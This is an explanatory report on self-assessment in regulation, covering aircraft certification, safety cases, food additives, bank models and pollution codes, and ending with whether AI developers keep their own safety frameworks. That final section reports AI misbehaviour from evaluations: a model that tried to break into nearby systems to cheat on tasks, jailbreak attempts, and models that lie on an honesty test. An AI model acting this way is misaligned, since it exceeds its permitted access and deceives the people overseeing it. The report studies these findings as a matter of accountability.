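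In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Some still raised concerns about MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger it. In 2016 colleagues dismissed one representative's concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. Boeing's reviewers had noticed the weaknesses behind both crashes, but raised them with their employer rather than the agency they represented.

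The FAA already knew that Boeing's representatives might side with the company. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a group of enforcement cases and agreed that the two top managers of the representatives' unit would not advocate for the company. It risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. The full $36 million would have been less than 0.05% of Boeing's gross profit during the period when most of the violations occurred, which was more than $80 billion.

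The agency also gave up its best chance to examine MCAS. According to Insurance Journal (2020), it first reserved the right to review the software but later delegated final approval to Boeing, and its certification engineers studied MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash. By then Boeing had made the software more powerful at low speeds. After that change, Boeing pilots rechecked the hazard in a simulator and kept the "major" classification, according to the NTSB. The House investigators say Boeing did not reanalyse which failures could trigger MCAS. Both accounts may be right, since a pilot can test the effect of a failure without studying its causes.

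The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, so its findings are worth checking against other sources. *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, also concluded that Boeing's representatives lacked adequate independence. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which suggests that better compliance with the old rules would not have been enough.

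### What changed after the crashes?

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related safety findings. It also approves the individual representatives who make delegated findings, and the act prohibits managers from interfering with their work.

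These rules closely match what went wrong with MCAS, but they still depend on the FAA's ability to resist pressure. When the agency tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure before letting the MAX fly again, Boeing improperly influenced the tests, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation. The watchdog also lists one of its 2021 recommendations as still open because the FAA has yet to update its rule on adding new technology to existing models, which is how MCAS reached the 737.

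The FAA has returned some of the work it took back from Boeing. Each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The agency stopped letting Boeing issue these for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months. Since 20 July 2026, it has again let Boeing issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 planes. In May 2025, the agency had already renewed the company's wider delegation for three years.

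Alternating weeks are a sensible test because the planes came from the same production system. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching, and the agency's announcement gave no figures. The test also covered only production, and the decision doesn't mean that Boeing is certifying the design of either model again (Airways, 2026). The test is therefore little help in judging whether Boeing would now classify something like MCAS correctly.

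FAA sign-off did not catch every defect. The FAA had issued every 737 MAX's certificate since 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Later that year, the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's oversight processes were not effective.

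### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its writers list what could go wrong, judge how likely and serious each hazard is, and show what keeps it under control.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the official review of the accident, published in 2009. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) explains that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe.

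The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the RAF lost Nimrod XV230. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Yet BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, according to the Haddon-Cave review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave found that the company had given the ministry and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, the misleading impression that the job was complete.

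Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fleet with a one in 30 chance of a catastrophic fire each year would still have about a 36% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The Nimrod had also changed during that time. In 1989, for instance, engineers permanently fitted equipment for refuelling in the air, and the aircraft caught fire shortly after refuelling that way.

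The assumption also changed what people looked for. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the team's task was to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, not to search for gaps. A reviewer with that task can collect a lot of accurate paperwork without ever examining the dangerous pipe.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. That can't be tested, but it is plausible because anyone could have inspected the fuel system and the hot pipe. Financial motives explain less here than at Boeing. BAE had a reason to finish the job cheaply, but the ministry's officials accepted the work even though their own crews were flying in the aircraft.

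### Food ingredients that the regulator never sees

Since 1958 American law has required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new food additive, unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. A company may decide for itself that an ingredient meets this test and sell it without telling the FDA, though the agency has encouraged companies to notify it since 1997. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013), a research and advocacy organisation, estimated that food could legally contain about 10,000 chemicals, including 3,000 that the FDA had not reviewed and 1,000 it did not know about.

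Tom Neltner and colleagues at Pew examined who made the safety judgement in 451 notifications that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made it in 22.4% of cases, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made it in 13.3%, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*. Expert panels made the judgement in the other 290. The Food Packaging Forum adds that no independent third party chose the experts in any of the 451 cases, and that one person sat on 128 of the panels, or 44%.

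Several food safety experts challenged the study. It shows that nearly everyone who judged these ingredients had a possible conflict of interest, but not that they judged wrongly or that any ingredient was harmful. However, it covers only the decisions companies chose to show the FDA, and they may have been less willing to submit weaker cases. Companies also withdrew about 15% of their notifications before the FDA finished evaluating them, and withdrawing did not by itself stop them from selling the ingredient.

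In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending this secret route to market. On 11 August 2026 the agency proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling a new ingredient, though they could start selling without waiting for its answer. For ingredients already on sale, companies could at first file a shorter report without the safety data, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026).

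The proposal would give the FDA a much better list of what is in food, but its enforcement is weak. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the FDA does not claim that failing to notify would make a food illegal. The agency would only count the failure as a factor when deciding which ingredients to review first. That gives a company little reason to notify if the FDA doesn't know its ingredient exists.

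The rule is also some way from taking effect. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, and companies would have about 20 months to comply after the FDA published a final version, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026). Opponents are likely to sue, and they can cite the FDA's 2016 statement that it lacked express authority to require such notices, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026).

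### Banks that predicted too few defaults

Bias in a safety case or a food panel is hard to measure because few of their judgements are specific enough to check. Bank forecasts are much easier to test. A bank estimates the chance that each borrower will default, and researchers can compare the predicted default rate across thousands of loans with the actual rate.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the older, standard approach, a bank's own risk estimates did not affect how much capital it needed. In 2007 Germany began letting banks use their own risk models to calculate this amount. A bank that predicted fewer defaults could then hold less capital against each loan and lend more with the same money, so it could profit from optimistic forecasts.

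*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual German loans to study how this worked. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages because the supervisor had to approve the model for each group of loans. The researchers could therefore compare loans that had already moved with loans still waiting. This helps separate the effects of the reform from those of the financial crisis, which began soon afterward. The crisis may have caused more defaults than expected, but it affected both groups.

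The banks reported lower risk for the loans under the new system, yet more of these loans defaulted. The estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low, according to a 2016 version of the paper by Behn and colleagues. At that rate, a bank that expected 2% of 1,000 borrowers to default would have planned for 20 defaults and had between 25 and 30.

Honest mistakes could explain some of this gap, since the models were new, but they don't easily explain why banks that gained more from low estimates understated the risk more. Banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported.

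This is strong evidence that self-assessment can produce biased results even after a regulator has approved the method. It comes from one industry in one country, so the size of the error may be very different elsewhere. But the pattern matches what the incentive inequality predicts, and bankers are probably not the only people who respond to incentives this way.

### Would government reviewers do better?

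Defenders of self-assessment usually argue that manufacturers know their products best. Boeing's experience with MCAS partly supports this, since its employees found the system's main weaknesses years before the first crash. Government engineers starting from scratch might have taken longer to find them. But the FAA could use this knowledge only if someone passed it on, and the people whose job was to do that were not required to.

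Regulators also lack staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and could not have repeated the work of thousands of Boeing engineers. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), set up by the US transport secretary, defended delegation as an effective part of the system. But in a draft 2020 survey that the House investigators cite, 54% of respondents in the FAA's certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately. They may have wanted to keep the work for themselves, but they also saw the results of delegation at first hand.

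A regulator with a small staff can still do a lot by checking the assumptions that matter most. FAA engineers could have found the problem with MCAS without redoing Boeing's whole analysis if they had asked for one simulator test with a broken sensor and all the alerts switched on.

The best argument for letting manufacturers do much of their own certification is aviation's safety record. In the 20 years before 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95%, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA delegated certification work to manufacturers throughout that period and expanded the practice in 2005, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

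It is much harder to tell whether delegation helped. Engines, pilot training and collision warnings also improved during those years, and there was no similar country without delegation for comparison. The average safety record can also be good even when a new design is dangerous. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that an unrepaired MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet.

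Aviation is also unusually good at correcting its mistakes. Everyone notices when an airliner crashes, independent investigators recover the flight data, and regulators can ground every plane of the same model within days. The MAX had flown for less than two years when the world's regulators grounded it. If a food ingredient slightly raised the risk of cancer, people could eat it for decades before anyone suspected a problem, and the FDA might not know it was on sale.

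## Do mandatory safety plans and industry codes reduce pollution and accidents?

Pollution is easier to study statistically than plane crashes because thousands of American factories must publish their toxic releases every year, and only some have had to review their own use of chemicals. State laws that made factories write plans to use fewer toxic chemicals appear to have reduced releases, even though no factory had to carry out its plan. The chemical industry's own code apparently did not reduce releases, and companies that joined it may have done worse than others.

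### Plans that nobody had to follow

In the early 1980s many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Coglianese and Nash write that by the end of the decade campaigners seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of chemicals. Industry instead negotiated the milder planning law that Massachusetts passed in 1989.

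Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used yearly data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to the laws with those elsewhere. She compared changes in releases, so a state that started with dirtier industry would not distort the result. Releases fell further at the plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste in the first place, for example by replacing a solvent.

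*Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, cites related work by Bennear, which found that plants under the laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did. That is a lot for a typical factory, but a few very large polluters can strongly affect an average measured in pounds.

A percentage is less sensitive to those giants. Bui and Kapon's *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (2011) follows 6,486 factories from 1988 to 2003 and estimates that state pollution prevention programmes lowered releases at the average factory by 11–15%. Average releases were 31% lower after a state adopted a programme than before, so between half and two-thirds of that drop would have happened anyway, as technology improved and other rules changed.

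Bui and Kapon also repeated the analysis with false adoption dates, one to four years before the real ones. They found no effect, which suggests that releases were not already falling faster in states that were about to adopt programmes. But the estimated reduction came mainly from states that had started their programmes before 1990. Under 3% of the observations from those states predate the programmes, so the researchers had little to compare the later years with.

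Their study covers technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, so it is also not a direct test of compulsory planning. Releases of chemicals that the Clean Air Act did not regulate fell by about 20% after free technical advice. Releases also fell when factories in the same industry in other states gained access to advice or seminars, presumably because useful methods spread through the industry. These results support the idea that many managers didn't know cheap ways to pollute less. They are weaker evidence on whether a state has to force managers to find out.

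Planning probably lowers releases in steps, one project at a time. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues (2015) studied 334,000 source reduction projects and found that the average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9–16% in its first year. Among electronics manufacturers that began projects in 2003, releases dropped that year and then moved roughly in parallel with those of other plants. The gain lasted but didn't grow, so a factory would need new projects to keep lowering its releases relative to other plants.

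### Can researchers trust the factories' figures?

All these results depend on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that Congress created in 1986. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how much they release to air, water and land. Most of the figures are engineering estimates rather than monitor readings. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011) points out that regulators cannot check their accuracy.

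Underreported data can still measure a change in pollution accurately if factories always underreport by the same percentage. Suppose a factory releases 100,000 pounds a year and always reports 20% too little, or 80,000. If it cuts its releases by 15%, it will report 68,000, which is also a 15% fall. But the comparison can mislead if a new law changes how the factory reports. The factory could report the same 68,000 pounds without cutting anything if it left out 32% of its releases instead of 20%.

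Reporting habits seem to change. Bui and Kapon found that reported releases rose by almost 22% in states that charged factories a filing fee. The fee gave factories no reason to pollute more, but it came with closer scrutiny of the forms, so factories may have started counting releases they had previously left out. This increase is larger than the 11–15% reduction the researchers attribute to the programmes as a whole. Penalties for failing to report lowered reported releases by about 23%, but almost entirely for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

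The direction of the error is therefore unclear. Managers would understate the improvement in their reports if planning made them notice forgotten leaks, and exaggerate it if planning made them optimistic about their new equipment.

Ranson and colleagues partly avoided the problem of managers understating releases by comparing chemicals within the same factory. A manager who understated everything equally would not create a gap between the chemical a project targeted and the others. They also found that changing raw materials reduced releases a great deal, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. If managers had been inventing success, they would probably have claimed it for inventory projects too. Still, a manager who has just paid for a project may overestimate its results, and only independent measurements could rule that out.

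Taken together, the studies are fairly good evidence that planning laws reduced pollution. The exact percentages deserve less confidence.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical plants had more than a dozen accidents in the 1980s that could have been similarly disastrous. The industry's main trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care. Each member had to identify what could cause an accident, write an emergency plan, train its staff and tell its neighbours about the risks. The code also covered pollution prevention, but it did not limit emissions or require particular equipment. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association confidentially.

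*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that one of the association's stated reasons for the code was to avoid costly government intervention. A company that did little itself could still get some of that protection from the code's reputation.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members did better than other chemical companies. Lenox described the work in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The study covered 1,500 companies and accounted for differences in plant size and products. Members had reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Lenox noted that membership cost little and that the association had no way to enforce the code.

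Members' slower improvement doesn't prove that the code did harm. Companies whose pollution was hard to reduce may have been more eager to join, or members may have made the easy reductions before the code existed. Controlling for company size and products would not remove either difference.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this selection problem with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a parent company's decision to join but should not affect pollution at the plant they were studying, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. For example, if a company joins because its Texas plant has attracted complaints, its Ohio plant becomes a member for reasons that have little to do with the Ohio plant itself, which makes it fairer to compare that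 plant with a non-member's. The method fails if the company runs both plants so similarly that the problems at the Texas plant also affect the Ohio plant.

They too found no benefit, and a review of the dispute by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) groups their study with King and Lenox's as evidence that such programmes can be counterproductive. Because two different methods gave similar results, the code is unlikely to have substantially reduced pollution in its first decade. The evidence that it increased pollution is weaker, because that conclusion depends more on how well each study dealt with selection.

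The association tightened the code in 2003, requiring members to adopt management systems that included performance measures and were certified by outside auditors. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that certification became compulsory for every participant in 2005. A company could no longer be the only judge of whether it had a working system. But an auditor can confirm that a company sets goals, trains workers and keeps records without finding that it pollutes less. ISO 14001, the widely used international standard for such systems, does not guarantee any particular level of performance.

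### What about accidents?

The pollution studies can't show whether Responsible Care prevented accidents, which was its original purpose. An explosion can kill a company's workers and destroy its plant, so the company has stronger reasons of its own to prevent one than to stop fumes that drift over a nearby town. The code might therefore have worked better for accidents than for pollution.

In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require large chemical facilities to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe could happen, and write and carry out a prevention plan. This duty is stronger than the one in Massachusetts, but its effect is harder to isolate because it applied nationwide, leaving no states without it for comparison.

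Coglianese and Nash recount that Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities and found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all influenced accident rates. His findings make it plausible that outside pressure improves safety, but they don't show how many accidents the plans prevented. Coglianese and Nash also cite a rough estimate that the rule's paperwork takes managers close to 100,000 hours a year. Across 15,000 facilities, that is less than seven hours each. A facility could apparently meet the paperwork requirements in about a day, though careful managers would presumably spend much longer on the safety work itself.

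### Volunteering under a regulator's eye

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The 33/50 programme aimed to cut releases by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies that joined had to file a plan, but the agency couldn't punish them for missing their targets.

*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the agency invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 joined. Only about one in eight firms took part, but they accounted for nearly 59% of the releases in 1990. By 1996 participants had cut their releases by 59.3% and non-participants by 42.9%.

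The programme may not have caused that gap of 16 percentage points, because the firms that joined may have been planning larger cuts already. The 1988 baseline also let them count reductions from before the programme existed. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) examined individual facilities and found that participation was not associated with the decline. Other researchers have found an effect, and the disagreement is unresolved.

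Innes and Sam's contribution was to ask why firms joined. The EPA officially called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining would not reduce inspections, but Innes and Sam suspected that firms expected it to. Their study of 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 found that the prospect of less scrutiny encouraged firms to join. Participants did then receive less scrutiny, and they reduced their pollution.

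If that is right, the programme worked partly because the agency could already inspect and prosecute these companies under other laws. But a regulator that rewards participants with fewer inspections will know less about whether they keep their promises.

A later programme in Ohio more clearly separates the effect of the regulator's attention from the effect of membership. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to set their own five-year goals for cutting toxic releases, and 44 of them joined. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) found that air emissions fell significantly at the invited facilities whether or not they joined. The invited companies learned that the state had noticed them, and some managers may have feared compulsory limits if releases stayed high. Joining still seems to have mattered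 for some chemicals, since participants made larger cuts in emissions that the Clean Air Act already covered.

### Why did the state laws do better?

The state laws applied to all firms, including reluctant ones, and obeying them gave a factory no special reputation. Responsible Care offered its members a good reputation that they could keep without improving much. But compulsion can't fully explain why releases fell under the state laws, because those laws only required factories to write plans.

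The most likely reason, based on Coglianese and Lazer's theory, is that planning uncovered improvements that cost little or even saved money. Many Responsible Care members were large chemical companies that probably already had environmental staff, so they may have learned less from another round of planning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Publishing the data probably helped, because neighbours and campaigners could see whether a factory's releases fell. But Responsible Care members had to publish their releases in the same inventory, so publication alone doesn't explain why the results differed. In Massachusetts, companies also knew that campaigners had recently come close to winning chemical bans and might try again if the plans achieved nothing.

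Many of the researchers and officials at a Harvard workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise thought that the largest environmental gains require big investments or a different business strategy. They doubted that planning rules alone would lead firms to make such changes.

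## Do AI developers keep the safety frameworks they write for themselves?

Each AI developer assesses itself against a safety framework it wrote, much as members of Responsible Care assessed themselves against a code their industry had written. Developers have sometimes followed these frameworks to their own disadvantage. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model because the model might have reached a threshold in the company's framework. But many of the promises are too vague for outsiders to check, and four leading developers have weakened their promises to pause.

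### How a framework works

Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. The company promises that if tests show a model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, it will add safeguards before releasing the model, and sometimes before developing it further.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025.

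| Part of the framework | What the company promises | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To define levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Full testing | To test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Test schedule | To test at stated times, such as before release | 9 |
| Weight security | To protect the model from theft | 11 |
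| Release safeguards | To block dangerous uses of a released model | 12 |
| Halt to release | To hold the model back if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Halt to development | To stop developing it if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Oversight | To have someone check that staff follow the policy | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the policy over time | 12 |

Almost every framework covers the security of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. All twelve companies planned to revise their frameworks, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

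Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urges OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to overrule the group.

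The company can also change the requirements. OpenAI has said it may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### One threshold, from test to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

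Before it had proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of dangerous actions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests supported the suspicion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise led by experts, it worked out how to take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

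On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for a release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company launched the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, first for a limited set of organisations and then for paying customers. Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest hacking abilities. The launch came 27 days after the first warning.

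OpenAI published some of the evidence for its decision. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, while Astra never tried.

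These are large improvements, but it is hard to say whether they are large enough. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%. The real risk is probably much lower, because repeated attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses automated filters and limits what risky accounts can do. But because "sufficiently" isn't defined by a number, an outsider can't tell whether Astra met a standard that OpenAI had set in advance or whether the results just satisfied the people in charge.

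### What have researchers measured?

AI companies made promises to the US government before most of them had safety frameworks. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments in areas including testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence that each of the 16 companies met them.

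The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had only five months to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Wang and colleagues gave a point only when a company's own documents showed that it had kept its promise, and they ignored leaks and news reports. A zero may mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies have a better excuse for not disclosing their work on security than on most subjects, since a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. Some of the companies also build few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

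The scores can also be too generous, because a company earns points by describing its own good conduct. A perfect score would not show that the commitments changed the company's behavior. The six highest scorers, all members of an industry group of leading developers called the Frontier Model Forum, might have done most of this work without promising the White House anything. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment. Such reports would be direct evidence of substantive constraint if anyone could verify them.

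In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied the frameworks themselves. In December 2025 they used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the same twelve frameworks that METR had compared. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and that of the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

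These scores are low partly because the standard was demanding, and SaferAI, the researchers' own organisation, had helped to develop it. Aviation also had decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have done much better without inventing new practices.

The study graded documents rather than conduct, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its promises. More importantly, it found that outsiders often can't tell whether a company kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

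Suppose a company promises to consider a pause if a model poses a severe risk. Its managers could keep that promise by testing the model, discussing the results for ten minutes and deciding that the risk is not quite severe. Singh and colleagues found similar wording, such as "where feasible", in environmental reports, but there a permitting authority could demand firmer wording. Most AI companies also lack a strong internal check. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a zero for internal audit, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

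### The disputes over xAI and Google

Violations of a safety framework are easier to spot when its commitments are precise. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that committed it not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models give answers that contradict what they appear to know. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9%, according to Brittney Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the AI companies.

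xAI replied that the limit did not apply, because it had designed the model for coding. There is something to this. A programmer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, while someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may have no way to check the answer. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A coding tool that gives a false account of its work could also hide a serious mistake. If xAI thought coding models needed a different limit, it could have set one before testing them, and nobody would have had to take its word for why a failing model was exempt.

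xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move such a score by about three percentage points in either direction, so a result of 49% is not reliably below 50%. A limit of 50% is also very permissive, since a model could pass while lying in almost half its answers.

It is unclear whether xAI meant the limit to be binding. In a passage that METR quotes, xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release.

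Google's case is less clear. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

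A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, people used the newer model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's tests.

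That inference is plausible, but it doesn't prove that Google broke its framework. Google may have kept its promise if it ran the additional evaluations before the launch but didn't publish the results. The reasoning scores also exaggerate the change if Deep Think spends more computing time on each problem than Gemini 3 Pro does, and a model that scores better on puzzles isn't necessarily more dangerous. But Google's first answer doesn't fit the wording of its rule, which depends on how much performance improves, not on the underlying model.

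Both accounts come from a single critical group, although it reported the companies' answers. In a third dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said its framework's wording was ambiguous. All three companies argued, at least at first, that the rule in question did not apply to the model. A company that decides when its own rules apply can usually find such an argument, and no outside body could settle any of these disputes before the models went on sale.

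### When a company rewrites its promise

A company can also escape a promise by openly changing it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. Dropping it did not break the old rule, so a study that only checks compliance would record no violation.

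Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the change, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If testers found a dangerous ability, the company might have had to slow down while its competitors carried on. This is the same incentive not to look that Coglianese and Lazer described. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but he works for the company, and people under such pressure may not notice its effect.

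Anthropic mainly argued, as it had before, that less responsible companies could take the lead if it paused alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also said that it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

This argument depends on two things that are hard to know: whether Anthropic's rivals would be more careless with the lead, and whether a pause would have influenced them, for instance by persuading a government that the danger was real.

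Critics objected to the broken expectation as much as to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Anthropic already had powerful competitors when it made the promise in 2023. In July 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate rules that cut their returns.

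The critics are right that outsiders should now put less weight on any promise that would require Anthropic to sacrifice a lot. Karnofsky may also be right that the old promise was distorting the tests. Without the promise to pause, the company has less to lose from an honest finding, but the finding also has less effect on what the company does.

If Anthropic's testers suspected that a model had crossed a threshold but could not yet prove it, the company would have had good reason under the old policy to wait for firmer evidence. The new policy would let it announce the suspicion without committing to a pause.

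The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. If every company may relax its rules when a rival does, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

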